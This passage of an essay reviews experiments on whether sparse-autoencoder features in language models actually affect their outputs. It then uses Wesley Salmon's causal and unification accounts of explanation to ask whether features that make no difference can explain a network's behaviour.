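Bal's toy network represents 22 of its inputs well, and its weights show which direction stands for each. Researchers often count such a direction as recovered if some dictionary feature points in nearly the same or the opposite direction. Bal set the threshold at an absolute cosine of 0.90. For each of the 22 inputs, Bal took 500 examples in which only that input was present, set the closest feature's strength to zero and recomputed the network's output. A match counted as causally inert if the feature was not active on any of the 500 examples, since removing a feature already at zero cannot change the output.

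Bal compared a good SAE, with 4 active features per example, and a deliberately poor one, with 13. In the first run, 2 of 22 matches were inert in the good SAE and 17 of 22 in the poor one. The poor SAE's figure, 77 per cent, is a share of all 22 closest matches. Only about one in ten passed the bar in that SAE, but the abstract presents the figure as a share of the features that passed. Bal later retrained both SAEs under stricter conditions and counted only matches above 0.90. This time 2 of 22 were inert in the good SAE and 3 of 18 in the poor one.

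All five of these inert matches have the same geometric cause. The toy network stores some pairs of inputs along a single direction with opposite signs. The SAE learns one feature for the shared direction, and because a feature's strength can't be negative, it responds to only one input of the pair. One feature in the good SAE matched two inputs almost perfectly, but it was active on every example of the first and never on the second. Removing it from examples of the first reduced that input's output 535 times as much as it changed the other outputs on average.

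The feature therefore does have an effect, and the mistake is to say that it represents the second input. Bal also steered the feature to a negative strength, which the SAE's encoder can never produce. This raised the second input's output 310 times as much as it changed the others.

Bal then applied the audit to a public SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts such as astronomy and beekeeping. Nobody knows the true directions in this model, so Bal estimated each one by comparing activations on 8 sentences about the concept with activations on 8 others, and lowered the threshold for a match to 0.5. Only 7 concepts had a match, and one of those matches was inert. With so few matches, the true rate of inert ones could be anything from under 1 per cent to 58 per cent. The other matched features were not very specific to their concepts. The median effect of removing a matched feature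 was only 1.63 times as large on its own concept's tokens as on other concepts' tokens, compared with 134 times for the good SAE in the toy network.

### Effects predicted from the weights

Liu and Deng first predicted what each feature does by multiplying its direction by the matrix that turns activations into logits. This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores estimate which tokens the feature would make more likely if it acted on the output directly. Liu and Deng called a feature semantic if its top tokens resembled one another in spelling and in the model's representation, and if a few tokens dominated the scores. Averaged over layers, about a quarter of the features in Gemma-2-9B and a fifth of those in Llama-3.1-8B qualified, although these shares depend on the chosen thresholds.

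The tests covered up to 100 semantic features at each of 8 layers per model. Each test used the text on which the feature was most active, cut off at the token where the feature peaked, and set the feature's strength to zero. The table gives the range of the median effects across layers.

| Effect on the next-token prediction | Semantic feature | Control feature |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the logit of the feature's top token | 0.8 to 7.1 | 0.02 to 0.13 |
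| KL divergence over the whole vocabulary | 0.016 to 0.38 | 0.0001 to 0.005 |

The semantic feature changed the logit more than its control in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the layer. The logit changes are large. If the other logits stay the same, a change of 0.8 in a token's logit changes its odds by a factor of about 2.2, and a change of 7.1 by a factor of about 1,200.

The controls are less informative because Liu and Deng tested each semantic feature at its peak but did not match the controls to it in strength. KL divergence grows with the square of a small change, so a control with a tenth of the strength would produce a hundredth of the KL divergence even if the output were equally sensitive to both. The median KL divergences differ by factors of about 20 to 770, so unequal strengths could account for much of the gap.

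In Gemma-2-9B, removing a typical control feature changed the next-token distribution by at most 0.0005, a twentieth of the change in the layer-10 experiment on GPT-2. The controls had almost no effect at the positions tested. But Liu and Deng had chosen controls that failed all their tests for a clear effect on tokens, and they did not test these features where they were most active.

A feature can also act by changing where the model attends. Liu and Deng used the weights of the next attention layer to predict which features make a token attend to just a few others, and which attract attention from later tokens. Removing a feature of the first kind changed the relevant attention pattern by a median KL divergence of 0.010 to 0.246, compared with at most 0.0017 for controls. Features of the second kind also had larger effects than their controls in 88 to 98 per cent of pairs, although the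 average change in attention was only around 0.001. These tests measure the next layer's attention, not the final output, so they don't establish that the features are causally relevant. But they show one way a feature could affect later predictions while barely changing the next one.

### Predicting errors and changing answers

Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested whether features that carry information about a model's errors affect its answers. They used eight multiple-choice datasets, three prompt formats and several orderings of the options. Classifiers trained on feature strengths at the last token of the prompt separated wrong answers from right ones fairly well. When given one of each, they assigned the wrong answer a higher probability of error about 72 per cent of the time.

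Many of these features might only track the format, the topic or the letter of the right answer, so the researchers screened out any that varied strongly with one of these. This reduced 81,304 candidates to 2,205. They ranked the remaining features by how well each predicted errors, kept the top 300, and then selected 55 whose directions were predicted to strongly affect the choice between the right letter and the strongest wrong one.

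They edited these features one at a time on up to ten test questions per setting, choosing the questions on which each feature was most active. They tried five edits: setting the feature's strength to zero, setting it to its average, and raising it by one, two or four standard deviations. The main measure was the margin, which is the right answer's logit minus the highest logit among the wrong answers.

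| Where the edit was made | Mean change in margin, selected features | Mean change in margin, random features | Edits that changed the answer, selected | Edits that changed the answer, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.158 | 0.135 | 0.19% | 0.13% |
| Answer options | 0.216 | 0.159 | 0.30% | 0.10% |
| Last token of the prompt | 0.154 | 0.237 | 0.80% | 0.59% |

The changes in margin are absolute values, so they include shifts towards and away from the right answer. Editing the selected features on the question and the options together corrected 0.19 per cent of wrong answers, compared with 0.06 per cent for random features. Nourbakhsh and colleagues found this difference statistically reliable. At the last token, however, the selected features moved the margin less than random ones did. After the researchers adjusted for edit size, the selected features kept a clear advantage in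 margin only on the answer options.

A small change in margin is still an effect. For two equally likely answers, a shift of 0.187, the average for edits to the question and options, raises the probability of the right one from 50 to 54.7 per cent and gives a KL divergence of about 0.004. Checking whether the answer flips is a much coarser test, since most changes of this size cannot reverse a clear preference. The experiment shows that how well a feature predicts errors is a poor guide to whether it can correct them, but it does not show that the selected features have no effect.

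The team also adapted HalluSAE, an earlier method for finding features associated with false answers. Its features changed the margin by 1.76 on average, more than ten times as much as the selected features at the same position, but did not correct reliably more answers. Of these features, 95.5 per cent failed the screen for format and topic in every setting. As in Harding's grammar example, a large effect on the output did not show that the features had the role they were labelled with.

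### Input features and output features

Arad and colleagues used the same projection onto the vocabulary to separate two roles a feature can have. For each feature they took the 20 tokens that its direction favours most. The input score is the share of the tokens that activate the feature most strongly that are also among these 20. For the output score, they gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and increased the feature's strength by ten times that of the most active feature. On such a prompt the score is approximately

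$$S_{\text{out}}\approx\Big(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p$$

where $p$ and $r$ are the probability and rank, after the change, of the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. A feature scores close to 1 if the change makes one of its own tokens almost certain to come next.

Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and features in between scored low on both. Few features scored high on both. Liu and Deng found a similar division in Llama-3.1-8B, where early features mostly recognise tokens and late ones predict them, so the pattern is not unique to Gemma.

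About 60 per cent of features had an output score below 0.01, but a feature with a low score can still affect the output. One feature at layer 8, which responds to the word "primary", has an output score of 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school" again and again, as if the previous word had been "primary". The score missed this large effect because "school" was not on the feature's list of 20 tokens. It also misses features that work through attention or make certain tokens less likely. Since this is a steering test, even a high score shows only what a feature can do when amplified.

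The score is more useful for its intended purpose of choosing features for steering. Without selection, 20-token continuations contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from the steered feature's list. Keeping only features with output scores above 0.9 raised this to 1.1 to 1.4, whereas discarding the same number at random made no significant difference. Part of this gain is unsurprising, because the score and the test result both rise when a feature produces the same 20 tokens.

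The selection also helped on AxBench, an independent benchmark that rates steered text for the intended concept, fluency and adherence to instructions. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the SAE scores that AxBench's creators published, but their own run without selection had already beaten those scores. Selecting features with output scores of at least 0.1 raised that run's AxBench score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Prompting the model instead of steering it scored about 1.07.

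*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour is not the best way to steer either. Features close to a probe's direction tend to steer about equally well, which the paper relates to feature splitting. These features may be redundant with one another.

### Removing features in groups

Even if no feature backs up another, effects that look negligible one at a time can add up. Suppose a model is choosing between two equally likely tokens, and removing any one of 50 features shifts the difference between their logits by 0.1. Each removal alone gives a KL divergence of 0.00125. If all 50 shifts go the same way, removing all the features gives 1.81, about 1,450 times as much. If the shifts go in random directions, the total shift is typically about 0.7 and the KL divergence about 0.06,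 roughly 50 times that of one feature. In both cases, someone who tested the features one at a time and treated any KL divergence below 0.01 as inert would wrongly dismiss the whole group.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, removed groups of features from five Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with up to about 9 billion parameters. Each model answered questions twice, once directly and once after writing out its reasoning. For questions where both answers agreed, the researchers recorded the SAE features active at the answer position in each run. They then removed from the direct run all the features shared by both runs and measured how much the probability of the model's answer fell.

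Removing the shared features lowered this probability far more than removing the same number of features active only in the direct run, which had almost no effect. The result held when the researchers matched the total size of the removed contributions, so it isn't explained by the differences in size that complicate Liu and Deng's comparison. The shared features were also nearly as important as the same number of features with the highest strengths.

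This is some of the better evidence that some features have little effect, because it comes from removing whole groups of features in real language models. If the features were only backing each other up, removing them together would have shown their effect. But the shared features remained in place and may have carried the same information. Wang and colleagues also tracked only the probability of one answer, so the removed features may have affected other tokens. The large effect of the shared group also doesn't show that every feature in it matters.

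### SAEs trained on untrained networks

A feature can be easy to interpret even if the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. A language model explained each of 100 features per SAE, then used the explanation to judge whether marked tokens in other examples activated the feature. In the larger models, these interpretability scores were often similar for trained and random networks.

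Random networks can produce interpretable features because they still give each token a consistent vector. Replacing every occurrence of a token with fresh random noise instead lowered the scores to about chance. Language also has a sparse structure, since most words and topics are absent from most sentences. A random network may preserve or even strengthen this structure, and an SAE can then pick it up. The features would accurately describe patterns in the text without reflecting anything the network had learned to do.

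Heap and colleagues found that features in random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range. This is what one would expect if those later layers represent more abstract things. The interpretability score did not capture this difference.

Two earlier studies had found clearer differences between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues found higher interpretability scores for a trained one-layer transformer, and Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained chess models. Heap and colleagues also found lower scores for random networks among their smaller models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. They argue that chess differs because useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare. Farnik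 and colleagues' later measure of sparse links between features also distinguishes trained from random networks.

These results show that an interpretable feature may be present in a network without reflecting learned computation. They don't show that the features of trained networks have no effect on the output, since Heap and colleagues did not remove any. Removing features would not be enough to show that they reflect learned computation, because removing a feature from a random network will usually change its output too. A stronger test would check whether removal has larger or more specific effects in the trained network than in its random counterpart.

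### How common inert features are

These studies do not provide a reliable estimate of how many features in a real dictionary are inert. Bal's 9 and 17 per cent are shares of matches between features and known directions, and those features can be active and affect the output on other inputs. Arad and colleagues' 60 per cent includes features with large effects on tokens outside a fixed list. Over 99 per cent of the edits by Nourbakhsh and colleagues left the answer unchanged, but so did over 99 per cent of edits to random features, and probabilities can change even when the answer does not. The eight features in the aircraft classifier whose removal changed no predictions may also have affected its probabilities.

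Redundancy can only hide a feature's effect, so it gives no reason to doubt the large effects of Liu and Deng's semantic features, or the finding by Marks and colleagues that a model could no longer choose the right verb form without a few of its features. The small effects that Nourbakhsh and colleagues measured are less reliable evidence that features are unimportant, because they edited one feature at a time in dictionaries where several features may share a role.

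The objection about rare inputs is weaker against the main tests. Bal constructed examples containing each input, while Liu and Deng, like Nourbakhsh and colleagues, chose texts on which their selected features were highly active. These choices give a feature a good chance to show an effect, but the results exaggerate how much it matters on ordinary text. The objection does apply to Liu and Deng's controls, which might have had larger effects on other texts.

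Bal's explanation of why good matches can be inert is based on a toy network and one training run for each SAE, and the follow-up on GPT-2 found only 7 matches. The other tests use models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, so strong causal effects are probably not limited to toy models. These effects are easiest to find in later layers, for features that promote a recognisable set of tokens. Many other features seem to have little effect on the next token when removed individually, but these experiments don't show how many are inert and how many act together with other features, on later tokens or in rarer contexts.

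To estimate directly what share of features have little effect on the output, researchers could take a random sample of live features and remove each one on ordinary text where it is active, both alone and together with its nearest neighbours. They would add up the KL divergence over the current and all later positions, then report the share of features whose total falls below each of several thresholds. With 400 features, the margin of error for each share would be at most about 5 percentage points.

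## What Salmon held about causes and unification

Whether a description that includes inert features explains anything depends partly on what an explanation is, so even an exact count of those features would not settle it. Wesley Salmon worked for decades on what an explanation is. He is best known for the view that we explain an event by showing what caused it, but by 1990 he also accepted a kind of explanation that need not trace causes.

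### Deriving a fact without explaining it

Salmon's view grew out of criticism of a model of explanation that Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim published in 1948. As Salmon recounts in *The First Decade (1948-57)*, they held that to explain a particular fact is to deduce it from true statements that include at least one general law. For example, this penny conducts electricity because it is made of copper and all copper conducts electricity. They also held that explanations and predictions have the same structure. The argument about the penny explains why it conducts if we already know that it does, and predicts that it will if we don't. Their formal definition has no requirement about causes, and Hempel later denied that causation is essential to explanation.

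In a standard counterexample, a sharp fall in a barometer's reading gives us good reason to expect a storm, and a law connecting such readings to storms would let us deduce that one is coming. But the reading doesn't explain the storm, because a drop in air pressure causes both. In *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, Salmon argues that the explanation fails because the reading and the storm have no direct causal connection.

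Philip Kitcher's 1989 essay *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* describes two more counterexamples. The first illustrates the asymmetry problem. If a flagpole has height $h$ and the sun stands at an angle $\alpha$ above the horizon, the shadow's length $s$ satisfies $h=s\tan\alpha$. We can use this equation to calculate either length from the other, but only calculating the shadow's length from the pole's height explains the result. The second example concerns irrelevance. It is true that all salt under a spell dissolves in water, so if a magician casts a spell on some table salt, we can deduce that it will dissolve in water, even though the spell has nothing to do with why it dissolves.

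We can also explain events that we could not have predicted. Most people with untreated syphilis never develop paresis, a late complication of the disease. If a mayor does, his earlier infection still explains why he has paresis and his neighbours don't. The philosopher Peter Railton made a similar point about radioactive decay. A particular atom may be very unlikely to decay within the next minute, but we know the statistical laws that govern its decay. Railton concluded that explanation depends on the laws and doesn't require high probability.

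### The ontic conception

Salmon came to think that these disputes rested on different ideas of what an explanation is. On the epistemic conception, at least in Hempel's version, an explanation is an argument showing that we should have expected the event. On the ontic conception, which Salmon shared with Railton and Alberto Coffa, explaining an event means fitting it into patterns that exist in the world regardless of what anyone expects. On the modal conception, an explanation shows that the event had to happen. Salmon rejected this third conception because physics suggests that some events don't have to happen.

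Hempel ended his main essay on explanation with the claim that science makes sense of phenomena by showing "that they fit into a nomic nexus", meaning a network of laws. Salmon noticed that this is already the ontic conception, and suggested changing the phrase to "how they fit into a causal nexus". On his version, one must know not only that a law covers the event but also how other things brought it about.

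In 1978 Salmon asked what explanation adds to description. He imagined a being that knows the complete state of the world at one moment, knows all the laws and can calculate everything else. He answered that it would still need to know which laws, processes and interactions are causal. He later thought this was a poor example, because a being that could work out everything would have no reason to ask why anything happened. But he still held that explanatory knowledge is knowledge of the mechanisms that produce the phenomena, and added that some of these mechanisms might not be causal.

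### Processes, interactions and marks

This answer is informative only if we can distinguish causal connections from other regularities. Around 1970 Salmon hoped to define causation through statistical relations alone. By 1980 he had given this up and was working on an account of causal processes and interactions, which he summarises in *Scientific Explanation* (Salmon 1990).

A process is something that continues through space and time, such as a ball in flight, a beam of light or a moving shadow. It is causal if it can transmit a mark, which is a change that persists after a single local interaction without anything further to maintain it. White light that passes through red glass stays red afterwards, so the beam is a causal process. A spot of light sweeping along a wall is a pseudo-process because it cannot transmit a mark. Red glass fixed at one point on the wall reddens the spot there,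 but the spot is white again as soon as it moves on.

Two processes interact causally when they meet and both change in ways that last. Colliding billiard balls interact because each moves differently afterwards, whereas two crossing beams of light continue unchanged. In the simplest case, a causal explanation links two interactions by a process. For example, a bat strikes a ball, which flies through the air and breaks a window.

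These mechanisms need not be deterministic. Salmon's favourite example is Compton scattering, in which an energetic photon collides with an almost stationary electron. Physics gives only a probability distribution for the angles at which they separate, although under the conservation laws each angle determines the other. We can therefore identify the interaction that deflected the photon even though we couldn't have predicted its direction.

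Salmon's definitions rely on claims about what would have happened in other circumstances. A beam of light that never meets a piece of glass is still a causal process, because it could have carried a mark. Salmon regretted that he could not avoid such claims. He explained how to test them by experiment but did not analyze what makes them true.

Kitcher argued that Salmon's definitions were too broad. Suppose a car scrapes against a wall. Its shadow then has the lasting property of being the shadow of a scratched car, so the shadow seems to carry a mark. If such properties count, almost any two paths that cross would count as interacting, because each acquires the lasting property of having crossed the other. Salmon could try to exclude contrived properties, but Kitcher gave another example that doesn't rely on them. A vehicle slides across an ice rink, and an object lands on the edge of its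 shadow and slides along at the same speed. The shadow's shape changes and stays changed, although a shadow is supposed to be a pseudo-process.

Kitcher also doubted that experiments could provide our first causal knowledge. A scientist tests what would have happened without some factor by comparing cases with and without it, keeping the other relevant conditions the same. Choosing those conditions already requires some idea of what causes what.

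### Chalk on a billiard ball

A process can also transmit a genuine mark that has no bearing on the outcome. Kitcher mentioned this problem in a note, and Christopher Hitchcock developed it into a central criticism in *Salmon on Explanatory Relevance* (1995). Suppose a player chalks a cue and strikes the white ball, which knocks another ball into a pocket. The white ball carries away both momentum and chalk, and it may pass some of each to the other ball. A complete list of processes, marks and interactions would include both, but it would not identify the momentum as the reason the ball went into the pocket.

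The list lacks a test of which properties make a difference. James Woodward's interventionist account, set out in *Making Things Happen* (2003), supplies one. Roughly, one variable causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second under suitable background conditions. The intervention must affect the second variable only through the first. Wiping the chalk off the white ball would not change the shot, but halving the ball's momentum could leave the other ball short of the pocket. The definition of a causally relevant feature has the same form, since a feature is causally relevant if changing it would change the output.

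The test also gives the right result for the earlier counterexamples. Pushing the barometer's needle down by hand does not bring on a storm, and lengthening a shadow by moving a lamp does not make the pole taller. The salt dissolves whether or not someone casts the spell.

Woodward's definition of an intervention uses causal terms, so it doesn't reduce causation to anything simpler. Woodward accepts this, but it leaves open Kitcher's question about where our first causal knowledge comes from. Difference-making also leaves out part of what Salmon wanted. We can establish that a switch controls a lamp by flipping it a few times, without learning anything about the wiring between them. To show how the switch controls the lamp, we have to trace the connection and check at each stage which properties matter.

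### Fewer assumptions, fewer patterns

On the unification account, we explain phenomena by deriving many of them from little. Michael Friedman proposed in 1974 that we understand the world better as we reduce the number of independent assumptions we make about it. The worth of a derivation then depends on what it contributes to our knowledge as a whole. In Salmon's restatement, understanding increases when a short message contains a great deal of information about the world. The difficulty for Friedman is how to count assumptions. Salmon shows that we can split Newton's law of gravitation into three laws, covering pairs of astronomical bodies, one astronomical and one smaller body, and pairs of smaller bodies. The evidence for these comes from planetary motion, falling apples and a laboratory experiment by Henry Cavendish, respectively. Kitcher therefore counts argument patterns instead,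 which are templates we can fill in to derive different conclusions. The best system derives the most conclusions from the fewest patterns. The patterns must also be stringent, meaning that they restrict how we may fill them in, because otherwise we could derive everything from the single template "$p$, therefore $p$".

Kitcher reverses the usual order of causation and explanation. Salmon would say that the height of the pole explains the shadow because it causes the shadow. Kitcher holds that "the 'because' of causation is always derivative from the 'because' of explanation", so we count the height as a cause because the best unifying system derives shadows from heights. He draws on David Hume's doubts about whether we can observe causal connections, and finds it implausible that a small child simply sees that one thing causes another. He thinks children absorb causal beliefs from earlier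 generations, who formed them while trying to organise what they knew.

Kitcher then has to explain the asymmetry between pole and shadow without appealing to causes. We already have a pattern for deriving an object's size from how it formed and what has happened to it since, and it works for flagpoles, mountains, organisms and stars. A pattern for deriving size from shadows works only for objects that cast them. Adding the shadow pattern would give us one more pattern than we need, and using it in place of the first would let us derive less.

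Kitcher argues that an object's disposition to cast a shadow under suitable lighting can't be used to widen the shadow pattern, because no single disposition covers every case. A sheet of clear glass would first need an opaque coating, a star would need its own light blocked, and the gut of an embryo would need unrolling. Joining these dispositions with "or" produces an artificial property, which he doesn't allow patterns to use. His argument requires an independent way to tell natural properties from artificial ones, and for this he relies on distinctions already present in the scientific language of the time.

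Eric Barnes raised a harder version of the problem in 1992. In Newtonian mechanics, we can use the planets' present positions and velocities to calculate where they were last year or where they will be next year. The pattern of deriving later states from earlier ones is as general and stringent as the reverse pattern, and neither needs an artificial property. The best system needs only one of them, but Kitcher's criteria don't determine which, even though next year's positions clearly don't explain this year's. A defender could reply that in many everyday processes it is hard to derive earlier states from later ones, since ice cubes of many shapes can melt into the same puddle. That might favour deriving later states from earlier ones overall, but it seems a strange reason for the direction of explanation in the solar system.

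Victor Gijsbers drew a broader conclusion in *Why Unification Is Neither Necessary Nor Sufficient for Explanation* (*Philosophy of Science*, 2007). He argued that unification is not sufficient because unification accounts fail to solve the problems of asymmetry and irrelevance, and not necessary because some explanations make our picture of the world less unified. Suppose doctors attribute two outbreaks of an illness to one contaminated well, then discover that one came from the well and the other from spoiled food. Their new explanation is better, even though it needs two assumptions instead of one.

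David Lewis had already asked Kitcher what would happen if the world were not unified. The real causes of events might then be a mixed collection that the most unified system leaves out. Kitcher answers that there are no causal truths independent of our search for order. In his view, the causal structure of the world is whatever emerges in the limit of inquiry, if scientists keep revising their beliefs by rational principles that include the search for unity. He allows that there might be many separate patterns even in that limit.

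Salmon, by contrast, held that causes exist whether or not anyone organises knowledge about them. In his 1984 book, *Scientific Explanation and the Causal Structure of the World*, he wrote that the unity of science lies in "the pervasiveness of the underlying mechanisms". Kitcher objects that this makes unity only a fortunate fact about the world, for which Salmon needs evidence. Salmon can accept this, since physicists have found the same few forces at work in very different phenomena and could have found otherwise.

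### What a causal history can leave out

Kitcher's strongest criticism of the causal approach is that a complete causal history can omit what explains an event. In one party trick, someone loops a telephone cord around a pair of scissors so that the cord looks knotted. The victim can free the scissors only by starting with a particular twist, and may struggle for hours without it. We could describe every pull on the cord and how it tightened the tangle, but the cord's topology explains the failure, because no sequence of moves without that twist can free the scissors.

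Another of his examples is the ratio of boys to girls at birth, which in one city stays close to 1.04 to 1 for a century. The full causal history would cover every conception and pregnancy in the city. Biologists give a much shorter explanation. Natural selection favours roughly equal numbers of men and women at reproductive age, and more boys than girls die before then, so slightly more boys must be born.

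These explanations still depend on causal facts, because the cord's topology limits what pulling can do and natural selection is a causal process. Kitcher concedes that a defender of the causal approach could broaden it to include constraints on causal processes. But the defender must then specify which constraints matter, and Kitcher thinks this depends on general theories that cover many cases. He makes the same point about the noble gases, which rarely form compounds because their outer electron shells are full. Full shells are only one part of each gas's causal history. We pick them out as the mechanism because we have a general theory of chemical bonding in which electrons in outer shells form the bonds.

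Mathematics is a harder case for a causal account of all explanation, because some proofs seem to explain a theorem better than others even though numbers and functions have no causes. Salmon could reply that his subject was explanation in the empirical sciences. Kitcher would not accept this, because he sees no sharp boundary between mathematics and science.

### From one kind of explanation to two

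Salmon changed his mind about whether quantum mechanics explains certain correlations between distant events. Physicists can prepare pairs of particles, send them far apart and measure each one. John Bell's theoretical work and Alain Aspect's experiments established that no local causal account can reproduce the correlations between the results, not even one in which the particles carry hidden instructions from their common source. Quantum mechanics nevertheless predicts the correlations statistically, with great precision.

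In 1984 Salmon held that quantum mechanics does not explain these correlations. In 1990 he held that it explains them in the unification sense, because it starts from a few very general principles and applies universally, but not in the causal sense, because it provides no local mechanism that produces them. Salmon compares this with the study of human institutions, where a detailed causal explanation is often unavailable in practice but possible in principle. For the quantum correlations, theory rules out the kind of causal explanation he had in mind.

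He also argued that many everyday events have explanations of both kinds. His main example is a boy on an aeroplane holding a helium balloon by a string. When the plane accelerates for take-off, the balloon moves forwards, although the boy expects it to move backwards.

In the causal explanation, the rear wall of the cabin pushes on the air next to it as the plane speeds up. This makes the air pressure higher at the back than at the front, and the difference pushes the balloon forwards. The same difference would be just enough to accelerate the air that the balloon displaces along with the plane. The balloon is lighter than that air, so it moves forwards relative to the cabin.

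A short calculation shows how far it leans. Let $M$ be the mass of the displaced air, $m$ the mass of the balloon and its helium, $a$ the plane's acceleration and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. Once the balloon has settled and is moving with the plane, the air pushes it forwards with a force of $Ma$. It needs only $ma$ to keep up, so the string must pull it back with $(M-m)a$. Vertically, the air pushes up with $Mg$ against a weight of $mg$, so the string must pull down with $(M-m)g$. The string therefore leans forwards from the vertical at an angle $\theta$ where

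$$\tan\theta=\frac{(M-m)a}{(M-m)g}=\frac{a}{g}$$

If the plane accelerates at 2.5 metres per second squared, the angle is about 14 degrees.

The unifying explanation uses Einstein's principle of equivalence, according to which an acceleration is equivalent to a gravitational field. Inside the cabin, a forward acceleration of $a$ acts like an extra gravitational pull of $a$ towards the back. Combined with ordinary gravity, this gives a total pull that points down and backwards, tilted from the vertical by an angle whose tangent is $a/g$. A helium balloon rises against gravity, so it leans forwards by that angle. The same reasoning also shows that keys hanging from a string will lean backwards by 14 degrees. A causal explanation of the keys would have to start again with different forces, because air pressure hardly affects them.

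Salmon considers both explanations legitimate and neither intrinsically better. Which one to give depends on the audience, and an explanation using forces and pressures would suit the boy better than one that appeals to Einstein. Salmon makes the same argument about peppered moths, which became darker as pollution blackened the tree trunks they rested on. The unifying explanation is natural selection, while a causal explanation would trace the chemistry of the moths' colouring and the births and deaths of individual moths.

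Salmon describes how causal explanation and unification fit together using Railton's notion of an ideal explanatory text, a complete account of everything relevant to an event. Scientists never write out the whole text, but different investigators fill in different parts. One may start from the most general principles and another from the detailed mechanisms.

These examples support a narrower conclusion than Salmon draws. In each, the unifying explanation cites something that affects the outcome. The plane's acceleration moves the balloon, and predators eat conspicuous moths. The examples show that an explanation can leave out the details of a mechanism, but not that it can succeed by citing something that makes no difference to the outcome. Only the quantum case involves a phenomenon with no local causal mechanism.

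### A strong and a weak objection

Salmon's work therefore supports two objections to an account that leaves out causes. The strong objection is that such an account explains nothing, however accurate or economical it is. The weak one is that it may explain by unifying, but it doesn't show how the thing works.

The strong objection fits Salmon's 1984 position on quantum mechanics. *The Fourth Decade*, part of a history of the subject first published in 1989, also supports it. Salmon writes there that on the ontic conception "mere subsumption under a law is not sufficient for explanation", and that a suitable causal relation is also required. But he makes an exception for quantum phenomena, so even this passage does not require causes in every explanation.

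The 1990 paper supports only the weak objection. In it, Salmon describes two aspects of scientific understanding. One is fitting phenomena into a general picture of the world, and the other is opening up a black box to see how it works. Quantum mechanics can provide the first without the second. In his example of the copper penny, a good answer to why it conducts electricity is that it is copper and copper conducts, but an answer to how it conducts has to describe electrons moving freely through the metal.

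For Salmon, the first kind of understanding requires the picture of the world that the evidence best supports. An economical description is not enough by itself, and a feeling of satisfaction is not the test. He also did not withdraw what he had written about the barometer. Someone defending the strong objection can still use that case and the shadow, but can't present the objection as Salmon's settled view. He mentions a suggestion by his student Kenneth Gemes that philosophers might do better to stop looking for a single definition of explanation. They could instead list the virtues an explanation can have, including unification and the exposure of mechanisms, and judge theories on each separately.

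## Does an inert summary explain anything?

Salmon's work suggests an argument against using a compact dictionary to explain what a network outputs:

1. A local dictionary compresses a network's activations.
2. Some of what it encodes makes little difference to the network's output.
3. To explain the output, we have to cite what makes a difference to it.
4. That part of the dictionary therefore does not explain the output, however compact it is.

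Salmon died in 2001, long before researchers trained SAEs on language models, so this argument applies his view to a case he did not consider. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, come close to making it. They cite Salmon when they define mechanistic explanation, and they cite Braun and colleagues for the point that some features in local dictionaries may have little effect. But they criticize such features using the physicist David Deutsch's account of good explanations, which leads to a different diagnosis.

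### How much of a dictionary the argument covers

The compression is undisputed. The public GPT-2 SAE described earlier encodes an activation in about a quarter of the bits the raw numbers take. The claim that features don't affect the output needs more care, because the evidence that some encoded content barely affects the output is stronger than the evidence that many whole features barely affect it.

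The best evidence that a dictionary can capture inert content is a direction in layer 10 of GPT-2 that a local SAE reproduces faithfully but that barely affects the model's output. The best evidence for whole inert features is that Wang and colleagues removed groups of features with almost no effect on the probability of the model's answer. The argument therefore applies to something real, but neither result shows that a particular feature is inert, and nobody knows what share of a typical dictionary the argument covers.

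Small effects can add up, so the argument applies only to sets of features that an experimenter can remove together, on the inputs in question, with little change in the output. Even then, the conclusion is a matter of degree, because features that slightly change the output also help slightly to explain it.

Even if the argument is right, a dictionary with some inert features may still partly explain the network's output. Someone who says that salt dissolved because it was in water and under a spell has still mentioned the water. But a local dictionary lists causal and inert features in the same way, so a researcher who reads through the active features can't tell which ones to cite.

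### Why-questions and how-questions

Salmon's work supports a strong and a weak form of the claim that an explanation must cite what makes a difference. In the strong form, an account explains nothing about the output unless it cites something that affects the output. The example of the barometer and the storm makes this plausible, but the strong form is not Salmon's settled view, because he made an exception for quantum mechanics.

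Salmon's reason for that exception does not apply to neural networks. Theory rules out a local causal account of the quantum correlations, but a computer running a network calculates every number from earlier ones, and an experimenter can record or change any of them. A causal explanation of an output is therefore always possible in principle. This is not quite enough to defend the strong form, because Salmon thought that events with a causal explanation could also have a unifying explanation.

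One of his examples is a baby in a pram. With the brakes on, the baby moves the pram along a smooth floor by rocking and bouncing. With the brakes off, the pram hardly moves. In principle we could explain this by adding up every force between the baby and the pram and showing that they cancel. We could also appeal to the conservation of momentum. With the brakes off, the baby and the pram are almost isolated from the floor, so the baby can't give the two of them any overall movement. This second explanation leaves out every individual push, but it includes the brakes, which determine whether the baby can move the pram along. Leaving out details of this kind is different from citing something irrelevant, such as the colour of the pram.

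The weak form is easier to defend because it requires only that an explanation of *how* a network produces its output cite what inside the network affects that output. Suppose a model continues "The teachers" with "are". If someone asks why, a good answer is that the subject is plural and that models trained on English text learn to make verbs agree with their subjects. This answer applies to many sentences and many models, and it mentions no features. If someone asks how this model does it, the answer has to identify something inside the model that represents the plural and changes the verb. Neither answer should cite a feature that is active on "teachers" but never affects the verb.

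The weak form is enough for mechanistic interpretability because researchers in the field study a network's internals to learn how it works. An inert feature does not help with that, even if unification is a good kind of explanation. People who want only to predict outputs, or to state general regularities in them, can study the outputs directly.

### Carried to the last layer and never read

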